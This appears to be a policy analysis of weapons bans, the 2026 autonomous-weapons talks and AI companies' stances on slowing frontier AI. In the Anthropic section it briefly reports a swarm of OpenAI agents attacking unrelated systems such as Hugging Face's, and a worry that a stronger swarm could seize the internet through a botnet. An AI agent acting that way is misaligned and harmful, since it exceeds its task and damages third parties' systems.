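| Poland | Landmines | 20 February 2026 | Has said it will produce mines |

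The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said in March 2025 that military threats from Russia and Belarus had increased significantly. They wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister said his country faced no immediate military threat but needed to prepare for a changed security environment.

Finland has described its plans in the most detail. Newdick (2026), in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*, reported in October that the country would restart domestic mine production. A Taiwanese news report, 程 (2026), *芬蘭擬佈百萬枚反人員地雷! 2030年代前恢復禁雷公約前庫存*, adds that production should begin in 2028, cost about 110 million dollars in total, and restore stocks to their pre-2012 level. The government had not yet signed a contract and said it did not intend to lay mines in peacetime.

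Ukraine told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the landmine treaty, but the treaty does not allow suspension, and a member cannot complete a withdrawal while it is at war. Ukraine therefore remains legally bound, despite growing evidence that it uses the banned mines. The limit on wartime withdrawal gives other threatened countries a reason to leave while they are still at peace, which may partly explain why Finland decided to leave without facing an immediate threat.

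The five countries that left were no better at making mines than before, and all were still much weaker than Russia, but they had come to see a Russian attack as more likely. Relative capability alone therefore cannot explain why they left, though being weaker than Russia probably made a cheap weapon that slows an invader more valuable to them.

Military usefulness does not fully explain the decision to leave the treaty either. In 2022 the Finnish armed forces said they did not consider anti-personnel mines critical. Latvia's commander said in January 2024 that far more efficient weapons were available, and in December Estonia's commander told parliament the country did not currently need to withdraw. The ministers recommended withdrawal three months later. They may have wanted to deter Russia and reassure voters, or they may have become less sure of American protection. In July 2025 Finland,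 Lithuania and Poland had plans to make mines, while Estonia and Latvia had announced no such plans.

Until they left the landmine treaty, all five countries voted for the yearly UN resolution promoting it. Like the votes in Risse's study, these votes showed what governments supported when they had to give up little to comply.

A greater threat does not always make a country leave the landmine treaty. Norway also borders Russia, but it has stayed in and criticised the withdrawals. Its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres, and it has long campaigned against mines and hosted the treaty negotiations in 1997. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Lebanon has joined the treaty, despite its long conflict with Israel. Lebanon still has many mines to clear, and may gain more from help clearing them than from the right to lay new ones.

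Lithuania is the only country to have left the cluster munitions convention, and Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) found no confirmed use of the weapons by any member since countries adopted the convention in 2008. But several countries on NATO's eastern border had never joined, and Mines Action Canada found new production in two of them, Poland and Romania.

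### When a ban affects outsiders

The landmine and cluster munitions bans had the most effect where outsiders depended on members. When Norway joined the cluster munitions convention, the United States had to remove the munitions it stored there. Saudi Arabia needed British arms, and manufacturers needed investors and foreign buyers. A nuclear-armed state depends much less on members of the nuclear ban, since it makes and funds its own warheads. Its closest allies mostly stay outside the ban because they want its protection.

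States that had not joined the bans were also more likely to limit their use of a banned weapon if they had another weapon for the same purpose and no war had made the banned one valuable again. The United States met both conditions for much of the 2010s, so it could observe many of the rules on landmines and cluster munitions without weakening its position against Russia or China. After 2022, Ukraine was short of artillery shells, and the United States had large stocks of cluster munitions that could make up for the shortage. The bans had not required it to destroy those stocks, so it could send them as soon as its policy changed.

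## The negotiations on autonomous weapons

Governments that want to restrict autonomous weapons have so far kept the main talks inside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whereas those that banned landmines and cluster munitions negotiated the bans outside it. Under the UN definition that JURIST cites, a person may still launch an autonomous weapon, but nobody approves the specific target. Edwards distinguishes these weapons from systems that suggest targets to a human operator, which armies have used in Ukraine and the Middle East.

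Some weapons already in service fit the UN definition. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the 1990s, is a drone that circles until it finds a radar and then crashes into it without further orders. Many warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without an order for each shot. A treaty banning all such weapons would take equipment from dozens of armed forces, but they would lose almost nothing if it banned only machines beyond all human control.

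### The talks from 2013 to 2025

In May 2013 Pakistan became the first country to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, and that November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss the subject. Experts and diplomats met informally for three years and then, from 2017, in an official Group of Governmental Experts. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument in 2018. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven principles, which created no new obligations. They included that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use.

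In December 2021 a small group of states used the consensus rule to block progress towards regulation. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, named Britain, India, Russia and the United States among them, and noted that all four were already developing autonomous weapons.

Supporters of new rules have mostly settled on a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, but they disagree about which ones to prohibit. Human Rights Watch (2022) wanted to prohibit weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control and all weapons that target people, and to require meaningful human control over the others. In the same year, seven European countries, including France and Germany, proposed a narrower prohibition on systems that operate entirely outside human control and a chain of command. Their proposal would still let an army use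 a drone that hunts soldiers in an area an officer has chosen, as long as the army followed the second tier's rules.

In 2023 the CCW's parties asked the expert group to draft "elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding. By September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. A year later Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states in favour of starting negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Nearly 130 countries also agreed that month on a text defining the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). But Løvold describes the group's final report as heavily watered down by the United States and Russia.

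### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly first passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and has voted on one every year since. Its First Committee, in which every UN member has a vote, considers disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does.

| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| Full Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
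| First Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The First Committee passed another resolution in 2026 with 163 votes in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

The United States voted for the 2023 resolution. In December 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and Human Rights Watch (2024) did not list the United States among the fifteen abstainers. A year later, the United States voted against, as did Israel, Burundi and the three earlier opponents, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

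The text had changed in the meantime. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York, which 96 states attended in May 2025. The 2025 resolution only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", though it also asked the CCW to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called this "a modest approach". The mention of negotiations may have put the Americans off, but the change from President Biden to President Trump more likely explains their reversal. American capability relative to other countries had hardly changed in a year.

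India moved in the opposite direction. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists it among the five opponents in November 2023. It abstained in December 2024, and in December 2025 it neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. India had objected that work in the Assembly would duplicate the CCW's, so it may have found the 2025 text easier to accept because that text did not provide for more talks in New York. Its view of a treaty seems to have changed less. In November 2026, Heute's *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026) named India, the United States, Russia and Israel as the states blocking binding rules.

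Also in December 2025, the Assembly demanded human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against this: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Yet Britain, France and the United States had said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a government may reject a rule that it already follows.

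### Eleven governments and what they can build

There is no agreed ranking of countries by their capability in autonomous weapons. Military budgets also cover tanks and pensions, and counts of leading AI models leave out the engineering needed to turn software into a weapon. The weapons a country has built, sold or used in war are a better guide, although armies keep their software secret and manufacturers may exaggerate how much a weapon does by itself.

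| State | Position | Its reasons | Evidence of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against a treaty | Existing law applies, and autonomy can spare civilians | Leading AI companies; announced a plan in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems |
| Russia | Against negotiating | Existing law is enough, and defence interests count too | Mass-produces loitering munitions; weak AI industry |
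| China | For banning a narrow class; abstained in 2024 and 2025 | States should ban only what escapes human control | Second in frontier AI; largest maker of small drones |
| Israel | Against a treaty | Existing law is enough, and autonomy can spare civilians | Has built and exported the Harpy since the 1990s |
| India | Against binding rules for now | A treaty would be premature | Buys Israeli loitering munitions and develops its own |
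| South Korea | Prefers rules that restate existing law | Existing law already sets the limits | Built a sentry gun for its northern border |
| Turkey | Abstained in 2024 and 2025 | States should first agree on a definition | Among the largest exporters of armed drones |
| Ukraine | Abstained in 2024, not in 2025 | Autonomy helps against jamming and a shortage of soldiers | Makes over a million drones a year, some with autonomous guidance |
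| Pakistan | For a treaty since 2013 | The weapons would make war easier to start | Has its own armed drone, as well as Chinese and Turkish ones |
| Austria | For a treaty; tables the UN resolutions | Machines should not decide who dies | Makes surveillance drones |
| Brazil | For a treaty | Existing law was not written for machine decisions | Large aircraft industry, few armed drones |

In a working paper of 4 November 2026, which Edwards quotes, the United States argued that states could adopt and update non-binding rules more quickly as technology changed, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the countries that ratified it. The United States also denied that anyone had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and proposed that the expert group spend five more years on a non-binding instrument. Russia argued in a 2024 paper, which it cited again at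 the conference, that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

None of these arguments concerns inspection, which should be the main obstacle according to Vaynman and Volpe's theory. A protocol could restrict the use of autonomous weapons without requiring inspections, like the protocol on blinding lasers. Governments may still doubt that their rivals would comply, but the United States and Russia mainly argued that new rules were unnecessary.

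### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda that day. On Tuesday Pakistan told delegates that they faced one decision that "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), they wanted states to negotiate it within one year.

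A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate the protocol by 2028. Løvold followed the text as it weakened.

| Time | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
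| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Treaty supporters made most of these concessions to win over Russia and the United States. By 2:00 on Saturday the text no longer committed states to anything binding, but Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation had said that the delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The conference finally asked the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether the instrument is binding after drafting it.

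Løvold argues that Russia and the United States got what they wanted, because each can still veto binding rules. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* said that a protocol was still possible and that the mandate was short. The United States did make some concessions, since it had wanted five years of work on a text that was non-binding from the start. But two years of drafting does not bring a binding protocol much closer if Russia or the United States can reject it in 2028.

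Russia's objections decided the final wording, so it is hard to tell how far the United States would have gone on its own. China's role is even less clear. The Jerusalem Post names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents, and Heute adds India, but neither lists China. That omission is only weak evidence that China wanted a binding protocol, because China could have opposed one and let Russia do the objecting.

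The number of supporters depends on the proposal. In December 2025, 164 countries voted for the General Assembly's resolution, and Stop Killer Robots counts 130 that support a binding instrument. Halfway through the conference, it counted 98 that supported negotiating one or were open to doing so. Only about a dozen backed the one-year deadline. The number falls partly because a third of UN members do not belong to the CCW, but some governments are evidently more willing to support a treaty than a deadline for negotiating it.

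### Rank and the awkward cases

Russia is behind the United States and China in AI and has trouble obtaining advanced chips. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that the V2U, a Russian drone that can choose its own targets, contained an American Nvidia processor. If followers favour restrictions, a ban that restrained both the United States and China should appeal to Russia, but Russia has opposed even the word "negotiate".

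Military usefulness explains why Russia and the United States both refused a limit more easily than their experience of using such weapons in war does. Russia is fighting a war with drones, and the United States is planning to buy them in large numbers. Russia's argument about defence interests also supports this explanation, although a government might say the same if its real aim were to catch up. Ranking countries by experience would make Russia a leader, along with Ukraine, and Russia's refusal would then fit the claim. But the United States has much less experience, so it would be a follower that refused a limit.

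China has voiced support for a treaty since 2016, when it suggested a protocol like the one on blinding lasers. In April 2018 its delegation endorsed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. The analyst Elsa Kania noted that the Chinese air force published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms on the same day. A 2022 Chinese paper proposed banning "unacceptable" weapons with five features: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout a mission, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

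Few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. China could accept this ban without giving up anything it is known to be building. A ban on use alone would also let it keep developing the prohibited weapons. China's position is therefore consistent, but it is weak evidence that followers favour restrictions, because the ban it supports would barely limit the leader.

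France and Germany, which both have advanced arms industries, have supported new rules too. The prohibition they propose also covers only systems outside human control. France has said that it will not develop such systems but wants to use partly autonomous ones. The second tier of their proposal would regulate the weapons they do want, so they would accept more restrictions than China, but their own forces could still operate under these rules.

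Pakistan and India fit the claim better than Russia and the United States. Pakistan has the weaker armed forces and asks for a binding treaty, while India calls one premature. Pakistan continued to support a treaty after both countries used drones extensively in their May 2025 conflict. But it has not joined the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons, so it does not support every restriction on weapons. It may favour a treaty on autonomous weapons because it depends on them less than on mines and nuclear weapons, and because it expects India to gain more from them than Pakistan would.

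None of the states in the table that could plausibly compete for the lead has pressed for a broad binding ban. Russia, Israel and India resist one, China wants a narrow one, Turkey has abstained, and South Korea prefers to restate existing law. Ukraine stopped abstaining on the UN resolution in 2025, but it still relies on increasingly autonomous drones. The governments that lead the campaign, such as Austria and Brazil, are unlikely to lead in these weapons. This division looks more like one between contenders and non-contenders than one between a leader and followers.

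### Ways around the veto

Article 8 of the CCW allows negotiations to start without consensus. As Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains, any party can propose a protocol, and the UN Secretary-General must ask the others whether to hold a conference. If at least 65 agree, the conference takes place, and states outside the CCW can attend. The 70 parties that already favour negotiations would be enough.

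However, states could regain their veto at the end of such a conference. The CCW requires states to adopt new protocols in the same way as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia could attend and argue that this rule still applies.

The General Assembly could instead call a conference that decides by majority vote, as it did for the nuclear ban. Supporters of a treaty could also hold their own conference, as Canada and Norway did for landmines and cluster munitions. In 2022, Human Rights Watch argued for moving the negotiations out of the CCW, citing its consensus rule, lack of deadlines and lack of common purpose. After the November conference, Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons would have to pursue rules elsewhere. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, had urged governments to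 use every mechanism "within and beyond" the CCW.

Campaigners made these proposals, but only governments can call the conference. Some governments may prefer to wait for the expert group's draft in 2028, particularly those that want the United States to take part. A separate treaty would also be easier to evade than the landmine ban, because a country outside it could turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one by changing its software.

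## Which companies support limits on technology they sell

Companies can lobby for or against rules on what they sell, though they can't veto a treaty. When a market leader asks for rules, critics often suspect that it expects the rules to hurt its competitors more than itself. Economists have shown how rules can have this effect, but the history of ozone-depleting chemicals shows how hard it is to prove that motive in a particular case.

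### Why a market leader might ask for rules

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs. Suppose a leading firm sells 100 units at $10 each and spends $8 on each, for a profit of $200. A safety rule then adds $1 to its cost per unit and $3 to its rivals'. If the rivals have to charge more and the market price rises to $11.50, the leader earns $250 on the same sales. It gains whenever the price rises more than its average cost does, as long as its sales don't fall.

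Safety rules often burden small firms more than large ones because many of their costs don't depend on a firm's size. An audit that costs $20 million a year takes 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company with sales of $20 billion, but 10 per cent at one with sales of $200 million.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle explained how groups with different motives can support the same regulation. Baptists wanted bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers wanted them because they sold alcohol illegally on Sundays. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers gained from it without having to argue for it. A rule can therefore be good, and its other supporters sincere, even if one supporter profits from it. A company that supports limits on its own technology may also have both moral and financial motives.

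A leader may also want rules because it fears the race itself but can't stop it alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that would rather slow down keeps racing if it expects its rival to race regardless.

A company behind the leader may oppose rules with high fixed costs but welcome a limit that applies only to the most advanced technology, because it could catch up while the leader waits. A supplier that sells equipment to every competitor earns more when all of them race, so it has a reason to oppose a slowdown whoever is ahead.

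### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, making about half of American output and a quarter of the world's, but they brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue.

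| Date | Event | DuPont's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Campaigners call for a ban | Promises to stop production if reputable evidence shows a health hazard |
| 1980 | US regulators propose wider limits | Joins an industry alliance against them, and soon drops most of its research on substitutes |
| September 1986 | Governments prepare for treaty talks | Supports an international limit on emissions |
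| September 1987 | The Montreal Protocol requires countries to halve CFC use by the end of the 1990s | Accepts the treaty |
| 4 March 1988 | Three senators have asked it to keep its 1975 promise | Refuses, saying that the evidence doesn't call for drastic cuts |
| 24 March 1988 | Nine days earlier, a scientific panel reported ozone loss over the northern hemisphere | Announces that it will stop making CFCs |

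DuPont opposed limits on CFCs in 1980 and supported them in 1986. It led the market throughout, so its rank cannot explain the change. *There's Money in the Air* (James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont expected the limits to give it a competitive advantage. CFCs were cheap, and many firms could make them. Substitutes would sell for several times as much and require research that DuPont was well equipped to do, but few customers would pay for them while CFCs remained legal.

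The company also wanted to avoid a disadvantage against European producers. A lawsuit was forcing the US Environmental Protection Agency to decide whether to regulate CFCs, and a US-only rule would have left European producers free to keep making them. An international limit would restrict those producers too.

The Montreal Protocol protected existing CFC producers from new competitors. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave each American producer an allowance based on its output in 1986, which froze their market shares. Prices would rise as the allowances shrank, and the EPA estimated that producers could earn between $1.8 billion and $7.2 billion in extra profit by 2000. Congress taxed CFCs from 1990, partly to recover some of that profit.

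Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), rejected the popular story that DuPont had a substitute ready and wanted the treaty to help sell it. The company had stopped most of its research on substitutes years earlier and still faced expensive development and toxicity tests. If DuPont was trying to gain an advantage over its British rival ICI, it didn't gain much, because ICI began commercial production of the main replacement for refrigerators in 1990, about as early as DuPont did.

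Commercial reasons explain DuPont's change of position in 1986 better than its change in 1988. In the twenty days between its letter to the senators and its promise to stop production, the evidence about ozone changed, but DuPont's prospects for selling substitutes hardly did. One of its own scientists had sat on the panel that reported the new evidence. Still, a company that earned most of its revenue from CFCs might have disputed the same report. DuPont had less to lose by accepting it, much as the United States had little to lose by giving up biological weapons.

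### What Anthropic proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that it had recently sped up because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

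His plan has three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support for legal reasons. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, because they could use such an agreement to raise prices or spend less on research.

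His sequel, published on 30 November, proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new model to build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports a proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

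Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and to improve its alignment with human intentions. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

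### How other companies responded

On the day he endorsed the first essay, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, saying it had too much safety work to do. He later accepted that safety measures "have significant costs" and said that progress would remain rapid, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was slightly more reserved, writing that the direction was right but "the details need working through", as Berkowitz reported.

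Elon Musk wrote only that "Dario is right". In March 2023, he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. His own AI company, xAI (now SpaceXAI), was only weeks old then and had no model in training. Berkowitz calls Musk's comment a shock because Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide appeals, but the 2023 letter was such an appeal.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown three days after the first essay. In a post described in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he argued that every company already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, because it would face "significant liability" for harm and customers would avoid agents that didn't do what they asked. He added that Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, for several months over safety and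 security without first asking its rivals to do the same. He repeated his opposition later that month, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, went further and saw no need for new laws either (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He thought companies should pause if they find that a product is unsafe, and otherwise "run as fast as they can".

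Companies on both sides of the disagreement about pace could accept a weaker agreement because they gave up little by signing it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a White House accord on 29 September that promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the meeting. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

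### The employees' letter

Many employees had raised the subject before their bosses did. In July 2026 they published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. It said that companies and countries might need "the option to buy time", but that each faced intense pressure not to slow down alone.

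The letter had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has a copy of an earlier list that breaks down 1,134 signatures by employer.

| Employer | Signatures on 28 July 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

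Google and Meta each employ many times more people than Anthropic, so the signing rates differ by much more than these shares suggest. The pattern could mean that people at the leading companies see the danger more clearly, that worried people choose to work at Anthropic, or that it is easier to sign when your boss has signed, as Amodei did. OpenAI responded with a company statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world might at some point need to pace AI.

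Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, seven weeks before Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. The two positions are compatible, since someone can want the tools for a slowdown without wanting to use them. But they show that a company's public stance may depend heavily on who runs it.

### Whether rank or business predicts a company's stance

The table below ranks companies by the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, as of November 2026. Anthropic's best model scored 65, and Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44.

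| Company | Rank of its best public model | Main business | Stance on a slower pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Top two | Closed models | Proposed it and wants it in law |
| OpenAI | Top two | Mostly closed models | Supports it |
| Google | Third | Advertising, cloud services, closed and open models, its own chips | Supports the direction |
| SpaceXAI | Below third | Part of a rocket and satellite company | Musk endorsed the essay |
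| Meta | Well below third | Advertising | Opposes coordination |
| Nvidia | Not competing for the lead | Chips | Opposes it |

These ranks are only approximate for September, when most of the companies took their positions, and they can change quickly. By late October, a Google model open only to selected users had taken first place.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI support limits, and Meta opposes them. Nvidia is left out because it isn't competing to build the best model. If Anthropic was the leader, as Karpf thought in September, the claim that leaders resist limits and followers favour them is right about three of the five companies and wrong about Anthropic and Meta. The opposite rule, that the top three support limits and those behind oppose them, is wrong only about SpaceXAI. But guessing that every company supports limits also gets four out of five right, so this comparison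 is no evidence that leading makes companies more willing to slow down.

A company's main business predicts its position no better. The rule that companies that mainly sell AI models support a slowdown, and those that mainly sell other things oppose it, is wrong for Google and SpaceXAI. It is right for four of the six companies, again the same score as guessing that all of them support limits.

Nvidia's stance has a plausible commercial explanation. Developers spend enormous sums on chips partly because their rivals do, so a slowdown might save them money and cost Nvidia sales. Nvidia would also gain if more organisations ran open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own chips. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft signed a letter defending these models in July. But Willison notes that OpenAI later signed too, so support for open weights doesn't separate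 the two camps. Anthropic didn't sign. In its own statement, it denied ever seeking a ban on open weights and asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. A crackdown would help whoever has the best model stay ahead.

The executives' earlier public positions fit all six cases. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two months earlier, Musk had signed the letter calling for a pause. Zuckerberg and Huang signed neither. This suggests that long-held beliefs matter, but a rule that fits six companies perfectly is easy to find once their answers are known. Signing in 2023 and endorsing an essay in 2026 also required little of them.

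### The charge of self-interest

Karpf objected that the leading company was proposing the rules while preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. He granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but didn't think the industry should police itself.

Amodei's remarks suggest that slowing down would hurt Anthropic less than it might seem. He told a conference in September that companies were using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the value AI could provide even if it stopped improving. A company with good models and many customers could therefore keep growing for years by selling what it had. A slowdown would do much more harm to a company that needed a breakthrough to win customers.

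Anthropic replies that it has already put its principles ahead of commercial gain. Amodei wrote in the sequel that the company had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes one such case, in which Anthropic rejected a Pentagon arrangement that OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept.

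Making a sacrifice does not by itself refute the charge. In Salop and Scheffman's theory, the leader's own costs rise too, and it gains because its rivals' costs rise more. A sacrifice counts as evidence against the charge when the company's rivals are free not to make it. Anthropic's delayed pretraining is the best example, because no rule required its competitors to wait. Even so, better protection of the weights also guards the company's most valuable property against theft. The 14-day wait is a much smaller sacrifice, less than a quarter as long as the shortest wait that Amodei wants the law to impose.

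Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent on the morning of the announcement. Investors may have expected rules to favour the company, thought the delay was unimportant, or valued its caution, but one morning's trading isn't enough to tell which.

Meta also voluntarily accepted a disadvantage when it delayed Muse, yet it opposes a coordinated slowdown, so a company's willingness to delay its own product doesn't predict support for making others delay theirs. Anthropic has itself argued that acting alone achieves little. A commentary on Amodei's first essay quotes the company as saying that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

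The proposal could both hurt and help companies behind the frontier. Audits and embedded evaluators have high fixed costs, which would burden small developers most. The speed limit could burden leading developers more. Anthropic's own wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, and if the law used the same trigger, a follower could catch up without waiting. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would usually want the opposite on both. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, agrees with both positions, but adds that the company sometimes does the right thing when it hurts its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

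Amodei's statements from when Anthropic was behind only partly support him. He asked the Senate for regulation in July 2023, when OpenAI was clearly ahead, so his interest in the subject predates Anthropic's lead. But he now writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in January 2026 he still thought legislation should start with transparency. His demands for a slower pace therefore came when Anthropic was ahead. His explanation is reasonable, since both the models and the risks had changed, but a company protecting its lead would have followed the same timetable.

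### Positions on actual bills

A company's position on a bill is better evidence of whether it supports limits than its essays are, because it may have to obey the bill. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. It would also have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. The threshold exempted small companies, so the bill would have been a poor way for leading companies to burden new competitors.

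| Company | Position on SB 1047 | Does the simple claim predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, the leader by most accounts | Opposed | Yes |
| Anthropic | Asked for weaker enforcement, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Partly |
| xAI | Musk supported it | Yes |
| Google | Opposed | No |
| Meta | Opposed, mainly because of its effect on open models | No |

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Signing a warning in 2023 was a weaker predictor of a company's position on the bill than of its response to Amodei's essay, since Altman and Hassabis had both signed the statement on extinction and their companies opposed the bill. OpenAI resisted the bill that came closest to becoming law, saying that Congress should write such rules instead. It had supported regulation in more general terms in May 2023, when it was even further ahead and Altman asked the Senate to create an agency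 to license powerful models.

In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder Californian law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. OpenAI did not endorse it, and asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead of its own rules. That year Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI. By September 2026 OpenAI's stated position had moved closer to Anthropic's. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for continued support of some state laws and for mandatory national requirements, including independent assessments and shared measures of progress towards self-improving AI.

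OpenAI and Anthropic changed rank while the technology at issue stayed broadly the same, which is rare among states. OpenAI became more favourable to rules as it lost its clear lead, which fits the simple claim, but Anthropic also became more favourable to them as it moved ahead. Something the two companies had in common is therefore a better explanation than rank. More capable models, the Hugging Face incident and growing pressure from the public and Congress could all have had this effect.

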